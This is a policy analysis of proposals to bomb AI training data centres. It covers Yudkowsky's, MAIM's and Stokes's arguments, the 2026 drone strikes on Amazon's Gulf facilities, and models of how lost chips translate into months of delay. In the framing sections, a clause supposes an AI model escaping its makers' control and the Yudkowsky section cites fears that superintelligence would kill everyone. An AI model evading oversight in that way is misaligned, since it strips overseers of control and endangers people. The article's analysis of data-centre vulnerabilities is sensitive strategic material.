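# Whether military strikes on AI training sites delay development or drive it into hiding

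## What a strike on an AI training site means, and who has proposed one

A strike on an AI training site would be an armed attack on the data centre, or linked group of data centres, where a developer is building a large AI model. The attacker would aim to stop or delay the model. Since 2023, several writers on AI and security have argued that states should prepare for such attacks or predicted that states will resort to them. The press covered the idea in September 2026 after a Washington think tank raised it in connection with China. No attack of this kind is publicly known. The closest case is Iran's bombing of Amazon cloud data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, during a wider war.

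### Training, compute and why the chips sit together

The AI models at issue are mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train a model, a developer runs examples through it, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Training produces a file of weights. Running the trained model, called inference, means loading that file onto chips and giving the model new inputs.

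Training a leading model occupies tens of thousands of chips or more for months, while one copy of the finished model can run on a few servers. The distinction between training and running a model is less clear than it was, because developers now do much of their training by letting a model attempt problems and reinforcing the attempts that succeed, and most of the work in that method is running the model. But a finished model is still a file that people can copy, so attacking after training ends is a different and probably harder task.

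Compute is the usual word for the computing power that goes into all this. A report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the think tank behind the September controversy, gives a plain definition: CNAS (2025) describes compute as specialised chips in massive data centres that supply the power to train, enhance and deploy models. For a single training run one can count it in operations:

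compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed actually achieved × seconds of running time

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, on roughly 25,000 chips. If each chip is rated at 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and achieves a third of that for 90 days, the run comes to about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If a strike destroyed half the chips, the developer could wait twice as long for the same run or settle for a smaller one. Experts cited in the study think a training run could need millions of chips by 2030.

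The chips sit close together because they constantly exchange data. Thousands of them work on different portions of the training data at once, and in the standard method they combine their corrections after each step before starting the next. As an illustration, a full set of corrections for a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, comes to two terabytes. A long-distance link of 100 gigabits per second would take about 160 seconds to carry it, leaving most of the chips idle. The cabling inside a single site has far more capacity. Engineers can compress the exchanges or make them less often, which makes training across several sites possible. A large site also lets a developer use the same power supply, cooling plant and staff for all the chips.

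The result is a few very large targets. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, and that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one Amazon-Anthropic site in Indiana. Vogt and Kollars (2026), in *Data Center Warfare*, expect such "megacampuses" to become high-value targets in future wars. On these numbers, the United States has the most to lose if states bomb each other's training sites, a point that American discussions of striking China tend to overlook.

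Chips are only one of the inputs. Researchers keep finding ways to reach a given capability with fewer operations, through better data, better model designs and better training methods. Algorithmic efficiency is the name for how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute, and modellers often multiply the two:

effective compute = compute × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose a strike destroys three-quarters of a developer's chips and algorithmic efficiency then doubles every year. After two years, the remaining quarter would provide as much effective compute as the full stock did before the strike, even if the developer buys no replacements. Researchers would still know their existing methods, but they might discover new ones more slowly because they need chips for experiments.

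### Pre-emptive and preventive strikes

Lawyers and strategists distinguish two kinds of first strike. A pre-emptive strike stops an attack that the striker believes is imminent, for example when enemy aircraft are fuelled on the runway. A preventive strike removes a threat that may arise later.

The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against each other, but its Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many states and lawyers read that right as covering an imminent attack. They usually take their test from the *Caroline* affair of 1837, in which British forces destroyed an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later demanded that Britain show a necessity "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Preventive force, which is used before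 an attack is imminent, fails that test almost by definition. To use it lawfully, a state needs authorisation from the Security Council, where the United States and China each hold a veto.

If a pre-emptive strike counts as self-defence, the state it hits has no legal right to strike back, whereas an unlawful preventive strike is itself an armed attack, so the victim may defend itself and ask its allies for help. The attacking state may need its own allies' bases and airspace, and those allies will also want to know which kind of strike they are joining.

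Most proposals to strike AI training sites are preventive. A training run is not an armed attack, and it harms another state only if the run succeeds, the model has the feared abilities, and either someone turns it against that state or it escapes its makers' control. An advocate of strikes can answer that a threat should count as imminent when the last chance to stop it arrives, however far off the harm. On this view, if the finished system would make defence impossible, that chance is the last weeks of training. The American government made a similar argument about terrorists and weapons of mass destruction in its 2002 National Security Strategy, but persuaded few other governments. The argument is weaker still for AI, because somebody has to know when those last weeks have begun.

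### From enforcing a ban to winning a race

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced general readers to the idea of airstrikes on AI training sites in a March 2023 article for TIME magazine. He believes that superintelligence, a system far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would most likely kill everyone if people built it with methods like today's. He therefore called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. States would shut down large computing clusters, track chip sales, and cap the compute anyone may use for training, lowering the cap over the years as algorithms became more efficient.

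Yudkowsky proposed airstrikes as a way to enforce an international moratorium on large training runs. If a country outside the agreement builds a cluster, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium. He named no particular adversary, and the enforcing states would have given up large training runs themselves. A treaty binds only the states that join it, so a country that stayed out would not violate it by building a cluster. To strike legally, the signatories would need Security Council authorisation or a very broad reading of self-defence. MIRI has since drafted an agreement of this type.

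Two years later, in March 2025, "Superintelligence Strategy" presented strikes as a deterrent. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Its central idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a condition in which rivals would preventively sabotage any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI, which deters every state from trying. The three argue that the leading powers are already in this position.

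Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang place bombing high on their ladder of measures, above espionage, covert sabotage and open cyberattack. They call it a kinetic attack, the military term for physically destroying things, and think it would probably be unnecessary. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates their argument as a forecast that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival builds superintelligence alone, and will therefore stop it by force, with cyberattacks or even kinetic strikes on the compute and energy infrastructure that training needs. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make a forecast too, but they also recommend what states should do to keep deterrence stable. They intend the threat of attack to deter rivals without anyone having to carry it out.

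Jacob Stokes raised a third purpose for a strike, which is to stop China from developing advanced AI first. He is deputy director of the Indo-Pacific Security Program at CNAS and worked on national security in the Obama administration. He published a report on 27 August 2026 and spoke about it at an online event on 3 September. Much of the coverage conflated the report with his remarks at the event.

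Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (CNAS, 2026) examines the choices that Washington and Beijing would face as one or both of them approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that reaches human level on a wide variety of tasks. It assumes for the sake of analysis that AGI is imminent or already exists, and makes no judgement on whether it will emerge. One of the nine recommendations in its summary is a "scenario exercise" in which officials would consider when and how the United States might intervene against a Chinese AGI project. Others are to open diplomatic channels with China, build a better way of tracking the inputs to AGI, and prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China has it first. Neither the summary nor the introduction mentions strikes.

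The report's passages about force reached the public through journalists who quoted them. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes on how a "laggard state" might sabotage the leader's systems by physical infiltration or by cyberattack, which "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". The same article includes the line that made the headlines, "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions." According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes presents kinetic attacks as the final option, which would "be the most dangerous and carry the most escalation risk". He reportedly means both preventive strikes before China develops AGI and strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese system, and he notes that planners would have to weigh the danger of a general war.

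At the event, Stokes said that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other parts of the American government should start working out how much they would have to know about a Chinese project to justify such measures. He compared this to how an earlier generation of officials learned about nuclear weapons and then worked "backwards from the science to the policy implications" (quoted in Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?*).

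So Stokes asked the government to study an option that he ranks as the riskiest of several. TechRadar's headline overstated this as "bomb Chinese data centers". Wilkins and TechRadar also say he treats AGI as inevitable, although he expressly declines to predict it. Still, the request is more than a thought experiment, because an agency that has worked out what evidence would justify a strike has a reason to start collecting it.

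Several of Stokes's own findings weaken the case for going further. He argues that a state with AGI would not automatically gain geopolitical dominance, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power at a reasonable cost, and sometimes could not. He finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and might never do so. He also allows that AGI's arrival may be "neither discrete nor observable". A government that cannot observe AGI's arrival cannot time a strike just before it, which defeats most of the last-chance argument for calling such a strike pre-emptive.

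### The reaction, and whether any government has taken up the idea

American critics focused on escalation. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, warned of a shooting war between two nuclear-armed powers and called striking data centres over how someone might use them in future "the height of recklessness". TechRadar asked whether China would then have the same right to bomb American data centres in self-preservation, and how anyone would verify that China had AGI. Given his purpose, Stokes is more open to the first question than Yudkowsky, who would hold every country to the same ban.

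In China, the state-run Global Times called talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". Its editorial also argued that if a country may label a rival's supercomputers a strategic threat and bomb them, it can also apply the label to chip plants, power grids and communications hubs.

Global Times stressed CNAS's close ties to official Washington. Kurt Campbell, one of its founders, later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the White House, and the newspaper warned that ideas like these could pass "through the revolving door into official policy". The warning implies that even a hostile reader saw the proposal as unofficial. CNAS takes no institutional positions, and a standing notice in CNAS (2025), another of its reports, attributes the content of its publications to their authors alone. A machine-written entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents,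 *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, classifies the proposal as a hazard because no strike had taken place.

All three proposals come from private authors, and none of the coverage of Stokes's report attributes a strike policy to Washington or Beijing. This is only weak evidence that neither government has plans for a strike, because armed forces rarely publish contingency plans. In public, the two governments appear to be moving towards talks. Stokes notes that their leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further discussion.

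### What the proposals depend on

Yudkowsky needs a strike to help keep a ban in force until someone knows how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. A much shorter delay might be enough for Stokes, provided the United States used it to get ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang need rivals to believe that an attack would do them enough damage to make racing pointless. All three proposals depend on how much time the developer would lose.

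The effect of a strike also depends on where development goes afterwards. A developer that has lost one large site may rebuild it, or may spread its remaining chips over several places, put them under rock, or hide them. In each case, its rivals will want to know what it is doing. But the developer will have strong reasons to keep inspectors and intelligence services out, and it is unclear how much they could still verify.

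## What a strike destroys and what survives it

A training project needs machines and information, including the weights, the code, the training data and what the staff know. Bombing a site destroys the machines there, but any information held elsewhere survives. The developer may therefore keep everything it has learned but lack the machines to use it.

The replacement times below are rough. They assume peacetime ordering and an owner with plenty of money.

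| Component | Does a strike on one site remove it? | Time to replace | What limits the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Yes, wholly or in part | A few months in an existing hall, a year or more from the ground up | Skilled labour, permits |
| Power supply | Equipment at the site, yes; the wider grid, no | Months for rented generators, two years or more for some large electrical equipment | Grid connection, factory queues |
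| Cooling | Yes | About as long as the building | Equipment orders, fitters, water |
| Chips | Those at the site | Weeks if the owner can reassign others, months to over a year for new ones | Chip production, memory, packaging |
| Internal network | Yes | Months, alongside the chips | Optical parts, testing |
| Weights | Only if no copy exists elsewhere | Hours or days from a backup, otherwise a new training run | Backup habits |
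| Code and training data | Only if no copy exists elsewhere | Hours to weeks from a backup | Backup habits, size of the data |
| Staff | Those present | Months for most roles, years for some specialists | Recruitment and training |

### Rebuilding the site

Much of the physical work can happen in parallel, so the slowest item determines when training can resume. According to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Speeds Data Center Builds, Boosts Trainium4 AI Chip Target*, Matt Wood of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, said in December 2026 that AWS had cut the time from signing a lease to having a site ready from roughly 30 months to about 12. AWS splits projects into smaller units and does about half the electrical and mechanical work in factories while the buildings go up. These are the company's own figures, and they exclude the time spent finding a site.

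Faster builds are possible. In 2024 Elon Musk's xAI installed 100,000 chips in a disused factory in Memphis in about four months, with mobile gas turbines supplying part of the power. But a developer can only repeat this if it finds a suitable empty building. AI chips also need far more electricity and cooling than ordinary servers. According to Vogt and Kollars, a rack of AI chips draws over 100 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 15 for a conventional rack, so a developer that borrows space in an ordinary data centre would first have to refit it.

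Getting power can take longer than building the data hall. Grid operators may need years to connect a new customer that draws hundreds of megawatts. A developer that rebuilds in the same place has an advantage, because it will usually keep its right to a connection, and the lines and power stations outside the site may still work. Some planned campuses would avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own power. Vogt and Kollars describe a proposal in rural Utah that includes its own gas pipeline and a nine-gigawatt power station.

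Production limits how quickly destroyed chips can be replaced. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), a newsletter article from a research group that tracks AI hardware, explains how few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan does nearly all of the leading-edge manufacturing and also the packaging, which joins processor and memory in one unit. South Korea hosts two of the three main memory makers. At Epoch AI's illustrative price of $40,000 a chip, 100,000 chips would cost $4 billion. A leading American developer could probably raise that, but it would still have to wait in line for the chips or pay another customer to give up its place.

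Developers outside the United States may also need American permission to buy advanced American chips. Export controls limit which chips Chinese companies can buy, so a Chinese developer would depend more on domestic production and existing stocks. Even close partners of the United States aren't guaranteed permanent access. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026) reports that G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, can buy advanced American chips without a licence only until 6 April 2027, unless it becomes a US company or the US government decides otherwise.

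A wrecked building may still contain working chips. If an attack cuts the power or ruins the cooling, the machines stop, but the owner can repair the damage or move the servers to another hall. Fire, smoke and water destroy more of the chips. An attacker would therefore learn from satellite pictures of a burnt roof that the site had stopped working, but much less about how many chips the developer had lost.

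### Weights, methods and the interrupted run

Developers already expect their training runs to be interrupted. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training at Meta on about 16,000 chips, most of them from hardware faults. To avoid starting over each time, engineers regularly save a checkpoint, which holds the current weights and the running averages that the training method uses to adjust them. After a fault, the machines load the last checkpoint and continue.

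Checkpoints protect a training run's progress from a bombing if the developer keeps copies at another site. For a model with a trillion weights, a checkpoint in a common format takes up about 14 terabytes. A 100-gigabit link, though far too slow for ordinary training between sites, could transfer that in under 20 minutes, so a developer could send a new copy several times a day.

Suppose an attack comes on day 60 of a 90-day run. If the last off-site copy of the model's training state is a day old, the developer loses one day of training and needs another 31 days on an equivalent cluster. If all the copies were in the building, it loses all 60 days and must start over. In both cases it also has to find a replacement cluster, which will usually take longer than repeating one day of training. Moving to a different type of chip adds weeks or months of engineering, because the software for splitting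 a model across thousands of chips depends on the hardware.

Whether developers keep copies of the weights outside the training site depends partly on how much they fear theft. Security advisers tell them to keep few copies and to restrict the connections through which the weights could be stolen. A secret government project might go furthest and keep everything at one isolated site, which would make the weights harder to steal but easier to destroy. An attacker still could not assume there were no other copies, and a single encrypted backup in a vault elsewhere would be enough to restore the run.

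Code takes up little space, and developers routinely keep it in several places. Training data is bulkier. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens (the word fragments a language model processes), or some 60 terabytes of text, and video would take far more. A developer that lost its only cleaned and sorted copy of a large dataset could need months to rebuild it, though most of the raw material would still exist on the internet or with the companies that sold it.

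The methods would survive a strike because most of the researchers who know them work in offices far from the chips. A strike would mainly endanger technicians, guards and builders. Their deaths would slow repairs and weigh heavily in any judgement of the attack, but the developer would lose little research knowledge. The developer's released models would also survive, because copies run for customers at other sites.

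### The Gulf strikes of March 2026

The Amazon data centres that Iran hit were cloud facilities, which rented computing and storage to banks, other companies and public bodies. None is a known site for training large models, and Epoch AI calls them "non-AI" data centres. Amazon did not directly answer when DefenseScoop, an American defence news site, asked whether they handled work for the US military.

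AWS groups its data centres into regions and divides each region into at least three "availability zones". The zones are physically separate but, according to *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026), within 100 kilometres of each other, so that one can take over quickly when another fails. This protects customers against a fire or power cut in one place, but much less against an enemy that attacks several zones in the same war.

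On 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, something struck an AWS data centre in the UAE and set it on fire. The fire service shut off power to the building and its generators while it put out the fire, according to an Amazon notice quoted by 404 Media. In a fuller statement on 2 March, which the outage tracker Pingoru reproduces in *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), Amazon said that drones had directly struck two facilities in the UAE and that another drone had come down close to a facility in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, disrupted power and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting.

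Two of the three AWS zones in the UAE were badly impaired. The third kept running, but some of its services failed because they depended on the other two. Customers had trouble with rented servers, file storage, databases and the web page for managing their accounts. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that standard recovery plans did not work because they assume that only one zone will fail at a time. The outage also affected some banking operations, but it stayed regional, unlike earlier AWS software faults that had disrupted services around the world.

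Amazon told customers to restore from remote backups and move to regions in the United States, Europe or Asia, but some did not move far enough. Kong, a software company, spent 2 March shifting services to the two healthy zones in Bahrain, according to its hour-by-hour record, *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026). In April a second Bahraini zone went down, and the whole region went down with it. By then most customers there had left, according to a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026).

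Customers who had left their data in Bahrain could not copy it out. MongoDB, a database company, told customers in a status notice, *Impaired Cluster Operations*, that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain, or change or migrate the databases there.

Amazon's forecasts became gloomier over the following months. On 3 March it reported progress at the UAE sites, although it had already warned that recovery would be "prolonged". On 30 April it said that restoring normal operations would take several months, and it suspended billing. It had already waived all usage charges for March, at an estimated cost of $150 million according to pcsceince's *Amazon stuck with months of repairs after drone strikes on data centers* (2026), a blog's repost of a news report. Its status page still listed more than 30 services as disrupted. (Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations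 to take months* gives 31 for both countries, while Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* gives 37 for the UAE alone.)

On 15 September, Amazon announced that data stored only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the three UAE zones was permanently lost, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones and replacing the damaged infrastructure there. Amazon promised a further update on the UAE "in the coming months" and one on Bahrain in early 2027.

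The Bahraini site may have been attacked again in between. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said on 21 July that their cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain, Altawell (2026) reports in *Iran's IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*. No independent source could verify the claim, although some later news stories treat the strike as fact. If it happened, part of the September loss may date from July.

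A handful of hits therefore put large commercial data centres out of use for more than six months. This doesn't show how long a determined developer would need to rebuild, because the fighting never fully stopped, most customers had gone elsewhere, and Amazon had little reason to rush expensive equipment into a place where Iran might bomb it again. A government that thought its national security depended on a training run would spend more and take greater risks, but its enemy would also have a stronger motive to strike again.

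Moving was easier for Amazon's customers than it would be for an AI developer. A bank's software can run on a small number of ordinary servers, which AWS has in 39 regions. Few AI companies have a second training cluster sitting idle. The developer could take chips away from its paying customers or from other research, but it would lose revenue or delay that research.

The lesson about backups applies more directly to AI training sites. Customers with backups elsewhere resumed work within days or weeks, while those without them permanently lost data, even though Amazon is one of the most experienced data-centre operators in the world. Amazon's public updates mention neither model weights nor interrupted training runs, so any conclusion about those rests on analogy.

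### Chip supplies, insurance and investment during the war

The war also threatened AI developers who had no buildings in the Gulf. The Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, mostly closed to shipping in March. That cut off about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas and raised gas prices in Europe and Asia by around 70 per cent. It also blocked exports of helium from Qatar, where producers extract it from natural gas. Chipmakers use helium to cool silicon wafers and keep reactive gases away from them.

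Epoch AI argued in April 2026 that even a long closure would probably not interrupt the production of AI chips. The Gulf supplies about a third of the world's helium, and the chip industry uses perhaps 24 per cent of the total. Without the Gulf's share, chipmakers would need roughly 36 per cent of what was left. They could outbid most other buyers, but some, such as hospitals with MRI scanners, would run short. South Korea said its reserves would last through June.

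Chipmakers had even more room to absorb higher electricity prices. TSMC spent about $3 billion on power in 2024, under 3 per cent of its revenue, and Epoch AI estimated that power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten the factories. The article was a forecast, written before the outcome was known, and its author calls the analysis tentative and disclaims expertise in war and in oil and gas. Supplies have recovered unevenly since then. EnterpriseAM's *Adnoc Gas has a potential new buyer for incoming extra supply* (2026) put Gulf crude exports back near pre-war levels in early November, but EnterpriseAM's *UAE SMEs are borrowing again, but the conflict's squeeze isn't over* reported in late October that a European customer of QatarEnergy was still buying replacement gas cargoes.

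This shock came from a region that makes almost none of the world's AI chips. A strike on Chinese training sites could start a war around Taiwan, where TSMC makes nearly all of the leading AI chips, and the attacker's own developers would then be short of chips too.

Investors have mostly continued with AI projects in the Gulf. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) found in late October that construction had generally continued on more than $100 billion of large AI projects, despite sharply higher insurance costs and some delays from the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Microsoft announced in September that it would invest more than $10 billion in the region by 2030. Stargate UAE, the first phase of a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, was due to deliver its first 200 megawatts by the end of the year.

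New commitments look less secure. Tahir Gok, a digital infrastructure consultant, told EnterpriseAM that several international developers had said their boards were more cautious about the Middle East. In September, Tom's Hardware relayed a report that OpenAI, which was expected to use a fifth of the Abu Dhabi campus, had still not signed a lease (*AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*). The UAE is considering a more scattered layout for the later phases. The attacks therefore seem to have raised the cost of building in the Gulf without driving builders away, though projects already under way would be the last to show a loss of confidence.

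### How much computing stands in one place

The amount of computing capacity a single strike could destroy depends on how the world's chips are distributed. In Epoch AI's 2025 data on large clusters, China had about 15 per cent of the capacity, a distant second to the United States. That figure is more than a year old, and construction has been very fast. The data also covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world total, and Chinese operators publish less about their sites than American ones, so China's true share could be noticeably higher or lower.

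Within countries, the trend is towards bigger sites. Besides the nine-gigawatt proposal in Utah, Vogt and Kollars list plans for an 11-gigawatt campus in Texas and a 7.2-gigawatt one in Montana. Together the three would draw about 27 gigawatts. Vogt and Kollars expect data centres worldwide to add 100 gigawatts by 2030. Developers often announce more than they build, but if even half of the 27 gigawatts is built, three places in the American West and South would hold a significant part of the world's new computing power.

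The share that a strike removes also depends on whose chips one counts. Suppose a country has 20 equal sites, and its leading developer owns four of them and trains its newest model at one. An attack that destroys that site stops the whole run and destroys a quarter of the developer's chips and 5 per cent of the country's compute. The run can restart from a backup once the developer frees enough of its other chips, or sooner if the government makes other companies hand over theirs.

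## How lost computing power turns into lost time

The delay from a strike depends on how many chips it destroys, how quickly new ones arrive, and how much the developer can still discover with the chips it has left. Replacement time can mostly be calculated, but the effect on research is far less certain and accounts for most of the disagreement between published estimates.

### How fast new chips make up the loss

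The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose a country's compute doubles every T months. A strike destroys a share f of it, and new chips keep arriving on schedule. After t months, the country has the compute it planned to have by then, minus the chips it lost. Its lag is the time since the planned curve stood at the level the country has now:

lag = −T × log₂(1 − f × 2^(−t/T))

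If a strike destroys 90 per cent of a country's chips, its computing power immediately falls to the level of 3.3 doublings earlier. This is a lag of 3.3T, where T is the doubling time. If new chips keep arriving as planned, the lag shrinks to 0.86T after one doubling time and to 0.17T after three, because by then the destroyed chips would have been a small part of the total.

Epoch AI's *AI scaling* provides a current value for T. On 18 November 2026 it reported that compute capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year, which means a doubling every 8.7 months. With that value, and assuming that the country grows at the same rate, the lags are:

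| Share of compute destroyed | Lag at once | After 8.7 months | After 17.4 months | After 26.1 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.6 months | 1.7 months | 0.8 months | 0.4 months |
| 50% | 8.7 months | 3.6 months | 1.7 months | 0.8 months |
| 75% | 17.4 months | 5.9 months | 2.6 months | 1.2 months |
| 90% | 28.9 months | 7.5 months | 3.2 months | 1.5 months |

The "at once" column makes the damage look worse than it is. A country that loses 90 per cent of its compute falls back 29 months, but it would return to its old level in 8.1 months because it now receives far more chips each month than it did 29 months earlier. Even a country that lost everything would recover in 8.7 months, which is one doubling time, because in that period it receives as much compute as it had in total before the strike.

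If the strike also cuts deliveries of new chips by 90 per cent, the country's compute stays at a tenth of the plan and the lag stays at 3.3T. The country then needs 29 months to regain its old level of compute.

An attack on chip production alone causes no lag on the first day, but the lag grows as the missing deliveries add up, whereas the lag from an attack on data centres starts large and shrinks. After one doubling time, half of the country's planned compute would have been old chips and half new ones, so losing 90 per cent of either half leaves it with 55 per cent of the plan. After three doublings, or 26 months, the country is about 19 months behind if it lost the deliveries and 1.5 months behind if it lost the original chips. The 19-month figure assumes that the factories stay out of action for the whole period.

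The choice of T matters a great deal. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of how long rival powers could sustain a pause in AI development, assumes that compute doubles every six months. Epoch AI also found that the capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) grew 4.6 times in a year, which means it doubled every five and a half months. A country that lost old chips and received new ones would therefore recover its ability to run agents faster than a count of raw operations suggests.

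Other forecasts point to slower growth. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors prefer to expand in steps and see the returns from each step before paying for the next. Because each step takes longer to build than the last, growth slows. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay, expects the compute used for training to grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. If total compute slowed by the same factor, T would be 26 to 35 months, and a country that lost 90 per cent of its chips would need that long to replace them. A strike during a construction boom therefore causes a much shorter delay than the same strike after the boom.

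### How fast algorithms improve

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of about 3.5 each year, much faster than the yearly doubling in the first section's illustration. The estimate comes partly from comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. In both families, models trained with more compute could complete longer tasks, and the relationship between compute and task length was about the same even though the companies used different algorithms.

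*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates that effective compute for training has recently grown about tenfold a year. That roughly matches the other figures, since growth of 2.6 times from hardware and 3.5 times from algorithms multiplies to about nine. Some modellers think algorithms alone now improve about tenfold a year. Nobody can measure algorithmic progress directly, because companies keep their best methods secret and an improvement can help more at one scale than at another.

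If algorithmic efficiency kept improving 3.5-fold a year, it would make up for a 90 per cent loss of chips in 22 months, even if no chips were replaced. This assumes that researchers keep making discoveries at the same rate. If a tenfold cut in compute slowed their discoveries by a factor of 3.2, the recovery would take almost six years.

Algorithmic progress is uneven. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that companies often find improvements equivalent to having about 1.2 times the compute, sometimes twice, and once in a while ten times. A developer that had lost 90 per cent of its chips would need about 13 of the small improvements, or one of the largest, to make up for the loss. Any forecast of the delay for a particular developer is therefore unreliable, even if the average rate of progress is right.

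To test its hypothesis that the key advances depend on compute, Epoch AI applied known improvements to a small model of about 165 million parameters and measured how much extra compute would have produced the same gain. An improvement that helps only in large training runs should show little benefit in a model this small. If many advances are of this type, a developer that loses computing power in a strike may know about a better method but be unable to benefit from it.

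### Why a tenfold cut slows progress about sixfold

A 2026 analysis estimates that if an AI company's research compute fell to a tenth and stayed there, its progress would become about six times slower (median estimate, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8). This assumes the company makes equal cuts to the compute it uses for experiments, for AI systems that do research, and for training new models.

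The slowdown is measured against a company whose compute stops growing at the same moment but isn't cut. It would be larger if measured against a company that keeps adding chips.

Earlier models multiply all the compute a developer has ever spent on training by its current algorithmic efficiency. That handles a sudden cut badly. If the modeller cuts the accumulated total to a tenth, the developer's best model becomes much worse overnight, although its weights may be safe in a backup. If the modeller leaves the total alone, each new algorithm improves all the training that the developer did years ago, so the cut hardly hurts. The 2026 analysis avoids both errors by applying an improvement only to the training that comes after it. In simplified form, its two equations are:

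growth of E per year = P × S

percentage growth of S per year = k × C^a × S^(−b)

E is the effective compute that has gone into the developer's best model. P is the speed of the training hardware, S is algorithmic efficiency, C is the compute available for research, and k is a constant. The exponent a measures how strongly research effort depends on compute. At a = 1, halving the compute halves the effort. The exponent b measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as the algorithms improve.

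On the day of the cut, P falls to a tenth while E and S stay the same, so E grows ten times more slowly. Algorithmic efficiency still improves, so each remaining operation contributes more and progress partly recovers. It settles once E and S grow at the same percentage rate.

To find the lasting slowdown, which we can call N, compare the cut company with the uncut one when both have reached the same E. At the settled rate, P × S / E is the growth rate of each company. The cut company has a tenth of the hardware and grows N times more slowly, so its algorithms must be 10/N times as efficient as the other company's. Two things therefore slow its research. Its effort is lower by a factor of 10^a, and its ideas are harder to find by a factor of (10/N)^b, because it has already used up more of the easy ones. Hence:

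N = 10^a × (10/N)^b

which rearranges to

N = 10^((a+b)/(1+b))

The formula gives sensible results at its extremes. If ideas never get harder to find, b is zero and N is 10^a, which is the loss of research effort. If they get harder to find very quickly, algorithms can't help and N approaches the full ten.

For example, if a = 0.5 and b = 1.25, values chosen here because they reproduce the median, the exponent is 1.75/2.25, or 0.78, and N is 6.0. Research effort falls by a factor of 3.2. The cut company also needs algorithms 1.67 times as efficient to reach each level of capability, which makes its next ideas 1.9 times harder to find. Multiplying 3.2 by 1.9 gives about six, the value of N. With a held at 0.5, the interval from 3.5 to 8 corresponds to values of b between about 0.1 and 4, so N depends heavily on b, which nobody knows well.

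Gan also assumes that research scales with the square root of compute, but applies this relationship directly to the pace of progress. A tenfold cut in compute would then slow development by a factor of 3.2, slightly below the interval.

The published figures come from a simulation, the AI Futures Model, which the analyst modified to use the new equations. At median settings, the slowdown ranges only from 5.2 to around 6, depending on the capability reached before the cut. If the cut comes two years before AI systems can automate writing research code, the median is about 5. Most of the uncertainty comes from the current rate of algorithmic progress. The other important input, the effect of compute on research effort, is based on a poll of AI researchers.

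The true slowdown could be more than sixfold, because the equations treat all training as one continuous run. Real developers sometimes have to restart from scratch, which takes much longer with a tenth of the chips.

Even stopping the growth of compute has a large effect. In one run of the unmodified simulation, using a single forecaster's settings, compute stopped growing at the start of 2027 and automated coding arrived in 2039 instead of 2030. The result depends heavily on the date of the stop, but it explains why advocates of treaties that cap compute can expect long delays without destroying anything.

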